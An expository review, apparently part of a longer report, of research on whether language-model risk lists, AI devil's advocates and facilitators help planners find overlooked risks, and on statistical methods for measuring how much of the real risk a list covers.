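Slovic and colleagues considered the mechanics almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, but their figures show that the mechanics did somewhat better. The mechanics made about 41% of the necessary adjustment, while students with the same tree made 16%. Only 29 mechanics took part, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a similar pattern, in which people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

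Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes (availability), think of them but count them under a remaining branch (ambiguity), or trust the tree's author to have included everything important (credibility). The experiment supported availability and ambiguity, but not credibility. To the extent that ambiguity is responsible, people did think of the missing causes, so the original figures exaggerate how much they overlooked.

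The manager could easily make the same error with a model's list. Suppose it has eight clear headings, such as training, backups and passwords, and ends with a note that other problems may arise. She sets aside forty staff hours for Monday's problems and divides them among the headings, with two hours for anything else. If the missing allergy warnings and test results alone would take fifteen hours, two is far too few. The note may not help much, because readers in the 1978 experiment were also told that the categories probably didn't cover everything.

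She might also underestimate the overall danger. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree gave a lower estimate of the chance that a car would fail to start, for any reason, than people who saw the full tree.

The comparison has limits. The students estimated shares and did not have to name anything missing. No one appears to have repeated the experiment with a risk list from a language model. A good list would also have fewer large gaps than a tree with half its branches removed.

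### What ChatGPT did to managers' forecasts

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research*, asked roughly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price. Half then discussed the price with peers and half consulted ChatGPT, and everyone could revise their forecasts. The ChatGPT group raised its forecasts by about $5.11 on average and the peer group lowered its forecasts by about $2.20 (Çelebi 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*). The revisions made the ChatGPT group's forecasts less accurate and the peer group's more accurate.

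They suggest several explanations, including ChatGPT's reliance on past trends and the managers' deference to an apparent authority. But everyone forecast the same stock, Nvidia, so the result depends heavily on how its price moved. If it had risen more, the optimists' forecasts would have been more accurate. The study also had no group of people who revised their forecasts on their own, so we can't tell how much people would have changed their minds anyway.

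The experiment also tested forecasting, not risk review. A manager who asks for risks is asking for bad news, so the answer may not make her more optimistic. The result is more relevant when she asks for a forecast, such as whether the import will finish by Saturday night, because a confident answer could lead her to drop a doubt she already had.

### When a list helps people think of more

Another experiment found that seeing a model's ideas can help people produce more of their own. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for people who write prompts for AI applications. The tool shows them news reports about related AI incidents and uses a language model to suggest who might use the application, who might be affected and what harm might follow.

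In a study of 42 people at Google, each person first spent up to ten minutes listing, without help, the harms that an email summariser might cause. They then worked on a program that detects toxic text: 14 used Farsight, 14 used a simpler version called Farsight Lite, and 14 used a written guide based on existing advice. Finally, they all listed harms without help again, this time for an article summariser.

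In the final task, people who had used Farsight named an average of 2.42 more harms than in the first. With Farsight Lite the increase was 3.00, while people who had used the guide named 0.14 fewer. Seven raters who did not know which aid each person had used judged the harms no less likely or severe on average. However, the raters barely agreed with one another, so this is weak evidence that quality did not fall. The experiment also had no list of the true harms, so it could count the harms people named but could not measure recall.

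The transcripts suggest how the tool helped. At first, most people asked how the AI feature might fail. After using one of the aids, more of them started by asking who would use it and in what situation. Some also combined ideas from the model's list. For example, the tool suggested that online moderators might use the toxicity detector and that hate groups might use it to find recruits, and one participant added that moderators might receive death threats from hate groups.

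This is consistent with the 1978 experiment, because a list can help someone think of more risks and still leave her underestimating the ones still missing. Several participants said they had adopted Farsight's categories, which helps if the categories are good but could narrow the search if an important one is missing. Many had never tried to anticipate such harms before, so a manager who has already moved several clinics' records might gain less than they did.

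### Her list before the model's

The Farsight participants made one list of their own before they saw the tool's suggestions. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, tested whether that order makes a difference. They asked 60 people to think of ideas that supported a health claim, for example that excessive daytime sleepiness increases the risk of certain conditions. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half only after writing at least three ideas.

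People who started alone ended with ideas that overlapped less with GPT-4's (0.65 on a measure of shared wording, against 0.90 for those who didn't start alone). This is partly inevitable, since they couldn't copy suggestions before seeing them. They also submitted more ideas, averaging 5.6 compared with 3.9, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.063). The rule requiring three ideas before any help may have contributed to it. The variety of ideas within each person's list did not differ significantly between the groups.

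People who used GPT-4 from the start also felt less in control and became less confident in their own creativity. One said the AI's speed made it seem pointless to put in any thought. A manager who feels that way may stop before she reaches the risks only she could know about. Working alone first took about two minutes longer on average.

Qin and colleagues told people not to worry about whether their ideas were true, so the study can't show which order finds more real risks. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested both orders on medical diagnoses, which have right answers. Clinicians received an AI's opinion either before or after forming their own, and both orders improved their diagnoses compared with conventional resources. This suggests that seeing the AI's opinion first need not ruin a person's judgement, though it doesn't establish that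 the two orders are equally good. But a diagnosis is a choice among conditions that medicine has already named, which is easier for a model to help with than finding a risk at one receptionist's desk.

There is still fairly little research on combining people's ideas with a model's. In 46 of the 61 studies in *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (2025), only the model generated ideas.

People may not notice the model's influence, either. In the 19 interviews reported in *Reactive Writers* (2026), writers felt in control of their text even while accepting AI suggestions that introduced new topics and framings. If the manager reads the model's list before deciding which risks she would have thought of herself, she may well get it wrong. A list she wrote and dated before reading the model's is better evidence.

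### When everybody asks the same model

Anchoring can harm a group more than any one person in it. Qin and colleagues cite research by Anderson and others, who found that people using a language model produced less varied ideas as a group than people using a different creativity tool. This can happen even if there is no difference in variety within each person's list, because four people can each write a varied list and the four lists can still be nearly the same.

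Qin and colleagues also cite an older study in which seeing other people's suggestions during brainstorming had a similar effect, making ideas less varied. But a colleague's suggestions usually reach only the people in one room, while a popular model may give much the same suggestions to every clinic that asks.

Suppose the site managers at the four clinics each have a 30% chance of thinking of the laboratory's closed inbox. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of them thinks of it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. If all four start from the same model's list and add nothing to it, that chance is just the chance that the inbox is on the list. If that is also 30%, asking four people adds nothing. A model with an 80% chance of listing the inbox would do slightly better than the four managers working independently, and using both would do better still, provided the managers write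 their lists before seeing the model's.

The evidence modestly supports having people list risks before they see the model's list. Doing so makes their ideas less like the model's and takes little time, though nobody has shown that it uncovers more real risks in a plan. In the clinics, the site managers and receptionists could each write a list alone while the model works from the goal and the supporting documents, without the plan or anyone's list. The operations manager would then show the model the plan, merge all the lists, and give everyone another ten minutes to add risks that fit under none of the headings. The Farsight results suggest that people may think of new risks at this point. Even if they don't, she should keep some staff free on Monday, because the car experiment suggests that people underestimate what a tidy list leaves out.

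## Does an AI devil's advocate change what a group decides?

After the clinics' staff merge their lists, they still have to decide together whether to move the records in a single weekend. The operations manager could add a language model to the discussion, either as a devil's advocate that argues against whatever the group favours or as a facilitator that draws out what people know. In experiments so far, such models have often changed how people felt about a discussion, and in one case how much information they shared, but they have seldom improved the decision.

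### When a person plays the part

In 1986 the researchers Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared three ways for a group to choose a business strategy. Some groups talked until they agreed, some used a devil's advocate, and some debated two plans built on opposite assumptions (dialectical inquiry). Both the devil's advocate and the debate led to better recommendations than consensus did, but the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their decisions more readily.

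Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that groups that argued produced significantly better recommendations than their members' average, while consensus groups did not, which suggests that argument helped groups use abilities they already had. Schwenk's 1990 review of laboratory experiments also favoured devil's advocacy over following an expert's unchallenged advice. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that past research found the same advantage for both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry.

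These researchers judged the quality of decisions, which can improve when people weigh facts they already know more carefully. The results therefore don't show that a devil's advocate helps a group find risks nobody had considered.

In 2001 Nemeth and colleagues found that assigned dissent stimulated less original thought than dissent from someone who sincerely disagreed. People assigned to dissent may argue half-heartedly, and they may worry about losing the group's acceptance. Using a language model removes the worry about acceptance, because no colleague has to risk her standing, but the objections may still be half-hearted, since the model has also been assigned to object.

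### What only one member knows

The receptionist's spreadsheet is a risk that a colleague knows about and hasn't mentioned. The psychologists Stasser and Titus devised a task, called a hidden profile, that models this situation. A group chooses among several options, and each member receives a different set of facts that favours an inferior option. The group can identify the best option only if members share what each alone knows. Groups often fail because they keep returning to facts that everyone has, and because people tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

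Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, tested whether GPT-4o could help groups make decisions. They asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each city had ten facts about it, each worth +1, 0 or −1 point. With all the facts, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each person's sheet gave only some of the facts, and on those Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron 1 or 2.

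Some groups had no help, some saw a single reminder to share what they knew, some had another human participant as a facilitator, and some had GPT-4o as a facilitator. The facilitators knew nothing about the cities. Their job was to draw out everyone's information and keep track of the pros and cons, so GPT-4o was not acting as a devil's advocate.

Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. This may be because GPT-4o called on quiet people by name. It addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators.

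| Help given | Groups in which everyone contributed a fact | Groups that chose Eldoron | Groups that would have chosen it by adding up the facts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 31% | 60% |
| One reminder | 44% | 21% | 48% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 30% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 23% | 63% |

The extra facts did not lead to better choices. The differences in the third column are small enough to be due to chance. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the effect of GPT-4o compared with no help could be anywhere from 23 points worse to 6 points better, so the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit.

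The last column suggests that groups went wrong mainly after they had shared the facts. If they had added up the points correctly, 63% of the GPT-4o groups would have chosen Eldoron, but only 23% did. Points for or against Myloria, the city that everyone's own sheet favoured, influenced the choice nearly twice as much as points for or against Eldoron. However, people may reasonably weigh facts unequally. The participants also earned the same fee whichever city they chose, so they had little reason to be careful.

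The increase in sharing is more encouraging for unknown unknowns than the unchanged choices suggest. To choose Eldoron, a group had to collect many small facts and weigh them against a shared first impression. The clinics only need the receptionist to mention her spreadsheet once and someone to make sure it is copied. However, people in the experiment had their facts in front of them and knew those facts were relevant. The receptionist may not realise that the move affects her spreadsheet, and she may not be at the meeting.

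### An advocate that argues back

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested a model that did argue, on a task with right answers. In the study, 350 people in 120 groups of two or three predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group discussed eight defendants and saw a separate AI system's prediction for each. The researchers had deliberately trained that system on skewed data, so it was often wrong about Black defendants with few prior crimes.

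GPT-3.5, now a very old model, played the devil's advocate in four styles. It challenged either the majority's initial view or the AI system's prediction. In each case it either made three short criticisms at the start or took part throughout, replying whenever someone argued for the position it was challenging.

Of the four styles of advocate tested, only the one that argued throughout against the AI system's prediction significantly improved accuracy compared with having no advocate. The improvement was about 0.14 of a standard deviation (p = 0.047). This is weak evidence, because if none of the styles had any effect and the tests were independent, a difference that large would still appear in at least one of the four comparisons about 17% of the time. The gain also came mainly on the kinds of defendant the AI system had been trained on, rather than the kinds it judged least accurately.

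People in these groups rated their own performance lower than people in any other condition did. They scored the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.82 out of 5, compared with 4.41 in groups without an advocate. Chiang and colleagues suspect that the constant argument caused some discomfort. As in the 1986 experiment, the approach that led to better decisions was less pleasant. A manager who chose an advocate by asking staff which one they liked could therefore easily choose one that helps less.

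Neither style that challenged the majority had a significant effect. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5's arguments may have been unconvincing, like those of a person assigned to dissent, or that the challenge made people less confident and less willing to talk. The result is discouraging for the clinics, where the manager would want the model to challenge the group's own plan. The successful style is closer to having one model challenge a plan that another model has drafted or approved.

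The experiment also gave groups little chance to discover unknown unknowns, because everyone in a group read the same profile of the defendant and nobody had private facts to reveal. When the advocate's questions kept returning to information that wasn't in the profile, participants made fun of it or became frustrated, since they had no way to find the answers. In a planning meeting, such questions could be useful because the group can look for the answers, for example by calling the laboratory to find out what happens to test results that arrive on Saturday.

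### One junior among three seniors

People may also keep quiet because they fear the consequences of disagreeing. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* by putting 48 people into 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could apparently decide whether the junior received part of her pay. Each group chose an employee to promote and a company to hire. The instructions encouraged the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bold one.

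Each group did one task unaided and the other with GPT-4o, which added a gentle counterargument about every eight messages. Participants were more satisfied with the discussion and its outcome when they had GPT-4o, and the juniors' ratings rose most.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* reports a larger experiment with 96 people in 24 groups, half of which used a second version of the system. In that version, the junior could secretly send GPT-4o an objection for it to rephrase and present as its own. The half that received only counterarguments matches the earlier experiment in size and design, so the two may share data and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The table shows the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

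| Juniors' rating | No AI | Counterarguments | Secret messages relayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the discussion | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The AI's counterarguments made the discussion more pleasant for juniors but did not make them feel safer disagreeing. Having the AI relay their messages was meant to protect them, but it made them feel less safe. Some watched the seniors dismiss their opinion because it seemed to come from a machine. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Only 12 juniors used each version, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

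The final decisions matched the seniors' preferences 80% of the time, and the AI did little to change those decisions. Neither task had a right answer, so the experiments can show whether juniors felt better but can't measure the quality of their groups' decisions.

The relay could fail in the clinics for a similar reason. Suppose a receptionist privately tells the model about her spreadsheet, and the model relays this to the meeting as "some staff may keep records outside the system". The manager may dismiss the warning as generic because it no longer includes the detail that made it credible. But if the message mentions a spreadsheet of patients due for repeat blood tests, everyone will know who sent it. The manager would probably do better to ask the receptionists directly and assure them that nobody will be in trouble for keeping such a list. If a receptionist still prefers to stay anonymous,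 the model should at least pass on enough detail for somebody to check.

### Agreement without better decisions

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, Google DeepMind, June 2026) reports two larger studies of AI facilitators. In total, 879 people divided a real donation budget of $7,200 among charities, discussing each decision in groups of three for five minutes. The first study, with 204 people, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators. The second, with 675, compared having no facilitator with two styles of facilitation by Gemini. In one style, Gemini mainly summarised the discussion. In the other, it looked for problems such as agreement without stated reasons and asked questions to correct them.

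The researchers measured how much closer together each group's individual allocations were after the discussion than before. Facilitation did not significantly increase this convergence. There was little room for improvement because the median group in the first round already scored about 91 out of 100 after discussion.

Even a clear increase in agreement would not have shown that the decisions were better. Four site managers can agree completely on a plan that leaves out the allergy warnings, and a useful devil's advocate might well make them agree less.

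Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but messages were no more evenly spread among members, and people wrote slightly fewer (14 per discussion instead of 15). GPT-4o did get more out of the quietest members in the hidden-profile task, but Alsobay and colleagues counted new facts rather than messages, and their participants had private facts to contribute.

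The facilitators did influence how people divided the money. On average, people gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with the questioning facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis, but both differences were too large to be easily explained by chance. Based on the transcripts, they suggest that the facilitators often repeated the budget splits people proposed, including unusual ones, and that this anchored the group to those splits.

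A model that summarises the clinics' meeting could do the same. If one person guesses that the import will take six hours and the model repeats the figure in each summary, the group may start to treat the guess as an estimate. The manager can tell the model to record who gave each figure and what it was based on, or to leave out figures that nobody has checked.

### Is making the list part of the benefit?

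In 2025 Klein argued that language models can write good pre-mortem lists but cannot replace what a team learns by making one. He had described some of these benefits in his original article, where he wrote that people who point out a weakness nobody else has mentioned feel valued, that their colleagues learn from them, and that the team becomes more alert to early signs of trouble.

The handling of test results at the clinics shows how this might work. Suppose the laboratory liaison tells the group how results arrive on Saturday night and where they go. If a doctor can't find a result on Monday, the nurses who heard the liaison will have some idea of what went wrong and whom to call. They might not make the connection if they had only read "possible interruption to laboratory data" as the fourteenth item on a model's list. A team session also gives the receptionist a chance to mention her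 spreadsheet.

A team could start its own session with the model's list, then explain which warnings don't apply, add details to those that do, and say what is missing. The Farsight experiment offers some support for this approach, since people named more harms on their own after using a tool that suggested some. But a tidy list can make people underestimate what it leaves out, and a busy team may treat the list as a substitute for its own discussion.

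None of the experiments above can settle this, because they tested advocates and facilitators rather than lists of risks. A suitable experiment would use the plan of a finished project whose unexpected problems are known, and give each team member some private facts about it, as in a hidden profile. Some teams would write their own list of risks. Each would be paired with a team that spent the same time studying and discussing that list. A third set of teams would start with a model's list and add to it. All the teams would then run the project in a simulation, with early signs of trouble appearing along the way.

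The first two sets of teams would have identical lists, so if the teams that wrote them noticed trouble sooner, Klein would be right that making the list matters. The third set would test the reply. A model's list would be a good way to open a session if those teams revealed at least as many private facts as the first set, named more of the real problems and noticed trouble just as quickly. If they named more problems but noticed trouble later, each side would be partly right, and a planner would have to decide whether naming more problems or noticing trouble sooner mattered more.

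The experiment would have to be large. If 30% of teams in one set caught a particular problem and 50% of teams in another did, researchers would need about 90 teams in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Alsobay and colleagues had about 70 groups for each kind of help, and Lee and colleagues had 12 in all.

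## How can one measure coverage of risks the planner never considered?

Coverage is the share of all real risks to a plan that a list contains. If teams review the plan of a finished project, a tester can count how many of the project's known problems each team named. But she can't calculate coverage, because she would also need to count the risks that every team missed and that never caused trouble.

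A planner who already has a list needs a narrower figure. Let R be the set of real risks to the plan, P the list she wrote herself, and M the model's list. She wants to know what share of the risks outside P the model's list contains:

coverage of unknown unknowns = (risks in both R and M, but not in P) / (risks in R, but not in P).

For the clinics, the figure is 50%, because the model named two of the four risks that the manager had not considered.

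The manager has to finish P before she sees M, and she should also write down the risks she considered and dismissed. Otherwise, a warning about flooding could look like an unknown unknown even though she had considered it and judged it too unlikely to list.

R is much harder to determine than P. A tester can replace R with a set of flaws that she planted, the combined lists of several experts, or a record of what went wrong. She can also try to estimate the size of R from the overlap between different lists.

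### Planted flaws

In 1972 Harlan Mills proposed estimating how many real flaws a program contains from the share of planted flaws a reviewer finds. Suppose a reviewer finds eight of ten planted flaws and sixteen real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewer has also found 80% of the real flaws, so the program contains twenty.

*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) cites an objection by John Musa and colleagues that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones. If a plan has 40 real flaws and the reviewer catches 80% of the planted flaws but only 40% of the real ones, the reviewer finds 16 real flaws. Mills's method assumes those 16 are 80% of the total, so it estimates 20 real flaws, half the true number.

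People who check planted flaws also tend to raise other concerns. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (2026), a paper on how to report the accuracy of AI judges in biomedical research, describes one set of 22 reviews. The reviewers confirmed 22 of 31 proposed flaws, rejected nine and added 79 concerns of their own. Nobody had established how thoroughly they searched, so the 79 concerns can't serve as a complete list of what the planted flaws left out.

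### Lists from several experts

A tester can ask several experts to list risks independently and treat the combined list as R. The number of experts matters a great deal, as peer review shows. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) analysed the reviews of 298 papers that the machine learning conference NeurIPS had sent to two separate committees in 2021. They used a language model to split the reviews into separate points and group those about the same issue.

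A paper's reviewers, typically seven or eight people, together raised 27 distinct issues, and 81% of these were each raised by only one reviewer. On average, one reviewer covered 20% of the issues, three covered 48% and six covered 83%, so each extra reviewer still added a good deal. A combined list from two or three experts would probably omit much of what a fourth would say.

Experts also make mistakes, and checking whether they agree doesn't necessarily reveal them. A model checked the reviewers' points against the text of 101 of the papers and found that the text clearly contradicted 18% of the concrete points. The papers contradicted points that both committees raised about as often as points that only one raised. The 18% may be too high, because the model read the final versions of the papers, and some authors had probably added what a reviewer found missing. Still, a tester should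 check each risk on its merits. If she kept only the risks that two experts named, she would discard most of the list without making it much more accurate.

Even a carefully checked list makes the model look better than it is. Every real risk that the model named is on the combined list, so any risk that nobody named is one that the model missed too. Adding it can only lower the model's coverage. The clinics' example shows how large the effect can be:

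| Sources combined | Known risks outside P | Found by the model | Apparent coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager and model | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Manager, model and receptionist | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| All three, plus a rehearsal | 4 | 2 | 50% |

The receptionist adds her spreadsheet, and the rehearsal reveals the fault in merging patient numbers. With only the first two sources, the model would appear to have found every risk.

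*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared nine attempts, some by people and some by models, to pick out the relevant studies for a review. Together, the attempts found 316 relevant studies. Seven of these appeared in only one attempt each, always one made by people. A combined list from the models alone would have omitted all seven and given no sign that they existed. The comparison also could not show how many relevant studies all nine attempts had missed.

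### What went wrong in finished projects

In a back-test, a tester gives a model the original plan for a finished project and checks whether the model names what went wrong. The torpedo experiment used this method with teams of people. The great advantage of a back-test is that the correct answers don't depend on anyone's ability to imagine risks.

The test has to use the plan as it stood before the work began. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026) describes a test on 24 research proposals that people had later carried out. One model looked for a decision that each proposal had left open. Another model then searched the finished paper or its code for evidence that the researchers had faced that decision, and a person checked the matches. The archive also held versions that the researchers had edited during the work, but the test used the originals. In the clinics' case, a plan revised after a rehearsal might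 already include an instruction to hold Saturday's test results.

The main danger in a back-test is leakage, where information about the outcome reaches the model. Suppose a model trains on a newspaper article reporting that the clinics lost a weekend of test results. If it is later asked to review the original plan, it may "predict" the loss from memory. This can happen even if the model never saw the back-test itself. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that any later text that reflects the outcome can reveal it.

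Telling the model to forget what happened doesn't work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably judge which of their knowledge comes from after a given date. The paper instead breaks a model's reasoning into claims, dates each one, and keeps only those it can verify were available at the time. A tester could likewise ask for the source behind each warning. The warning about test results would pass if it followed from the contractor's notes and the laboratory's timetable, but a model that knew the outcome could still have used that knowledge to decide where to look.

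A model that can search the web needs further barriers. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) limits searches by date, uses a second model to discard results that mention later events, restricts the dates its other tools can reach, and blocks pages likely to state the outcome. The second model is necessary because a page with an old date can contain a recent update.

The tester can also leak the answer through her choice of questions and cases. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that questions written after an event are often so specific that nobody would have asked them beforehand. "Could the old inbox reject test results?" is such a question. Using only plans that ended in disaster also hints at the outcome, if the model can detect that it is being back-tested. The tester should include projects that went well and ask the same general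 question about every project.

The safest choice is a project that ended after the model's training cutoff. Comparing such projects with older ones can also show how much leakage matters. If a model names 70% of the problems in projects that could be in its training data and 40% in those that couldn't, leakage may explain much of the gap, though the newer projects may also have been harder. If the projects are long, planners may be using a newer model by the time enough projects have ended.

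Even without leakage, a back-test counts only the risks that materialised, which favours a model that names likely ones. Suppose a plan has four risks with a 50% chance of happening and six with a 5% chance, and a model names only the four likely ones. Its coverage is 40%. But an average of 2 likely risks and 0.3 unlikely ones will happen per project, so over many such projects the model will appear to have found 2 out of every 2.3, or 87%. It would miss the rare problems, which may include the most serious. A back-test also leaves out any risk that staff quietly fixed and any failure that nobody noticed.

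### Estimating the total from two lists

In theory, capture-recapture can estimate how much a list of risks covers by comparing it with a second list. Biologists use this method to estimate how many deer live in a forest. They catch some, mark them and release them, then catch a second group and count the marked ones. If half of the second group have marks, the first catch probably included about half of the deer.

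Let the lists contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ real risks, with *m* on both, and let *N* be the unknown total. The first list contains a share *m*/*n*₂ of the risks on the second. If the two reviewers worked independently and every risk was equally easy to find, the first list should contain about the same share of all the risks, which is *n*₁/*N*. Setting the two shares equal gives

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

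Suppose two reviewers of a plan much larger than the clinics' find 24 and 30 real risks, with 12 in common. The estimated total is 24 × 30 / 12 = 60. Together they find 24 + 30 − 12 = 42 different risks, so their combined coverage is 70%. About 18 risks remain unseen, which would give the planner a reason to keep looking.

The formula depends on risks being equally easy to find, and they aren't. Imagine a plan with 100 real risks. Thirty are obvious, and each reviewer has an 80% chance of listing any one of them. The other seventy are obscure, and the chance is only 5%. On average, the lists would look like this:

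| Risks | Total | On each list | On both lists | On at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 30 | 24 | 19.2 | 28.8 |
| Obscure | 70 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 6.8 |
| All | 100 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 35.6 |

The estimated total is 27.5 × 27.5 / 19.4, or about 39 risks. The two lists together hold about 36, so they appear to cover 91% of the risks when they actually cover 36%. The estimate is too low because the lists overlap heavily on the obvious risks, which both reviewers found, and the formula gives a smaller total when the overlap is larger. Most of the 64 missing risks are obscure, and these are the most likely to be unknown unknowns.

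Lists that influence each other cause a similar problem. In the clinics' example, all six of the manager's risks are among the model's eight, so the estimated total is 6 × 8 / 6 = 8, and the model's list appears complete. If the model had seen her list, it could have copied the six. Even if it hadn't seen her list, both relied on a plan that doesn't mention the spreadsheet.

Other errors raise the estimate. If one reviewer studies only the laboratory and the other only the reception desks, their lists will hardly overlap, and the formula will give a huge number of unseen risks. *“Not Used Elsewhere” Is Not “Unused” in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives an example from research on citations between mathematical results. One program looked for citations by label and another for citations by name. Authors normally use one or the other, so only 21.4% of the citations by label were also found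 by name, which inflated the estimated total.

False alarms also inflate the estimate. Suppose someone had a complete list of the clinics' ten risks and compared it with the model's twenty warnings, of which eight were right. Without removing the false alarms, she would estimate 10 × 20 / 8 = 25 risks, two and a half times the true number. Someone therefore has to check every warning before counting the overlap.

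### The record in software inspection

Software engineers have used capture-recapture for decades to decide whether to inspect a document again. Briand and colleagues tested it on requirements documents, which describe what a program must do, that professionals at NASA had inspected. The documents included specifications for a cash machine, with 29 known defects, and for a parking garage, with 27. For every possible group of two or more inspectors, the researchers estimated the total number of defects from the inspectors' lists and compared it with the known number.

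The estimates were usually too low. No method was accurate enough to use with fewer than four inspectors, and even the best method had a median error of more than 27% with three. With four or five inspectors, methods that allow some defects to be harder to find than others had median errors between 5% and 16%, although individual estimates could be much further off.

Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that the method underestimates the remaining faults, because inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. They tried to correct this with a factor based on experience. One could, for example, measure the error in past inspections and adjust the next estimate by the same amount. However, *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) found theoretical limits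 to such adjustments, and its data confirmed them.

The results with four or five inspectors are fairly good, but a plan is a harder case. Every inspector had read the documents containing the defects, so each had some chance of finding them, but nobody can find the receptionist's spreadsheet by reading the clinics' plan.

### What the rare items suggest

With more than two lists, a statistician can use the risks that only one or two lists contain. If many risks appear just once, there are probably others that narrowly escaped notice. If nearly every risk appears several times, the reviewers may have found most of what they are able to find. One estimate of this kind, by the statistician Anne Chao, is

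estimated total = *D* + ((*k* − 1)/*k*) × *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1) / (2(*f*₂ + 1)),

where *D* is the number of different risks on the lists, *k* is the number of lists, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the numbers of risks on exactly one list and exactly two.

Liu and colleagues applied this formula to the NeurIPS reviews. Reviewers raised 27 issues per paper, but the estimated total for a typical paper was about 90. By this measure, one reviewer raised about 6% of the issues, and all of a paper's reviewers together raised 31%. The estimate may be too high because it includes mistaken criticisms and because the model that matched the issues may have missed some duplicates. But, as the researchers note, it also excludes any issue that reviewers of this kind would never raise.

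Chao's formula is more accurate than the two-list formula when some risks are hard to find, but it still greatly underestimates the total for the plan with 30 obvious and 70 obscure risks. Four reviewers would together list about 43 of the 100. Putting the average counts into the formula gives a total of about 52, so coverage would look like 83% when it is 43%.

### Asking the same model many times

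A manager who can't recruit four experts can easily get ten lists of risks from a model and apply the same statistics to them. But the statistics then estimate how many more risks the model would list if she kept asking.

The simplest measure is the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next answer will be new. It divides the number of answers seen exactly once by the total number collected. In an example from *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026), a model answered the same question about oil producers fifteen times. It gave six different answers, one eight times, two twice each and three once each. The estimated chance of a new answer is 3/15, or 20%.

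To test the estimate, they assumed that 21 answers remained unseen, each with a true probability of 1%. The true chance of a new answer was then 21%, very close to the estimate, but Chao's method estimated only 2.25 unseen answers, not 21. The fifteen replies had covered answers with a combined probability of about 79%, but only 6 of the 27 possible answers, or 22%. "80% coverage" could refer to either measure, and a planner looking for rare risks needs the share of possible answers.

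When each of a model's replies lists several risks, the whole list should be treated as one sample. In *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, Eriksson (2026) points out that things found together, such as butterflies caught on the same day, are often not independent, and treats each day's catch as one sample. Eriksson also imagines animals that all live in one cave, so that an explorer finds either all of them or none. The records that the clinics' receptionists keep privately may be similar. One conversation could reveal several of them, but without it, a model may mention none of them, no matter how many lists it writes.

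Suppose the manager asks the model for ten lists and her colleagues check every warning. The lists contain eight of the ten real risks. Five appear on three or more lists, one appears on two, and two appear on only one. An eleventh list has roughly a 20% chance (2/10) of adding a new real risk. Chao's formula estimates the total number of real risks as 8 + 0.9 × (2 × 1)/(2 × 2), or about 8.5, so the lists seem to cover about 95% of them. They actually cover 80%, because the model has almost no chance of naming the spreadsheet or the fault in the merger.

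Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a related method on a much larger scale. They repeatedly asked models to name diseases or mathematical theorems, checked each answer against outside databases, and merged different names for the same thing. They then estimated how many more each model would name if asked for 100 times as many answers. GPT-4o had named 702 theorems, and they estimated that it could name 1,189.

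Their results for diseases show why this isn't an estimate of what exists. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, named 763 human diseases, and the estimate was that these were 100% of the ones it would name. But the database the researchers used to check the answers contained 11,872, so the model had named about 6% of them. Similarly, a model can run out of new warnings about the clinics' weekend long before it has named all the risks.

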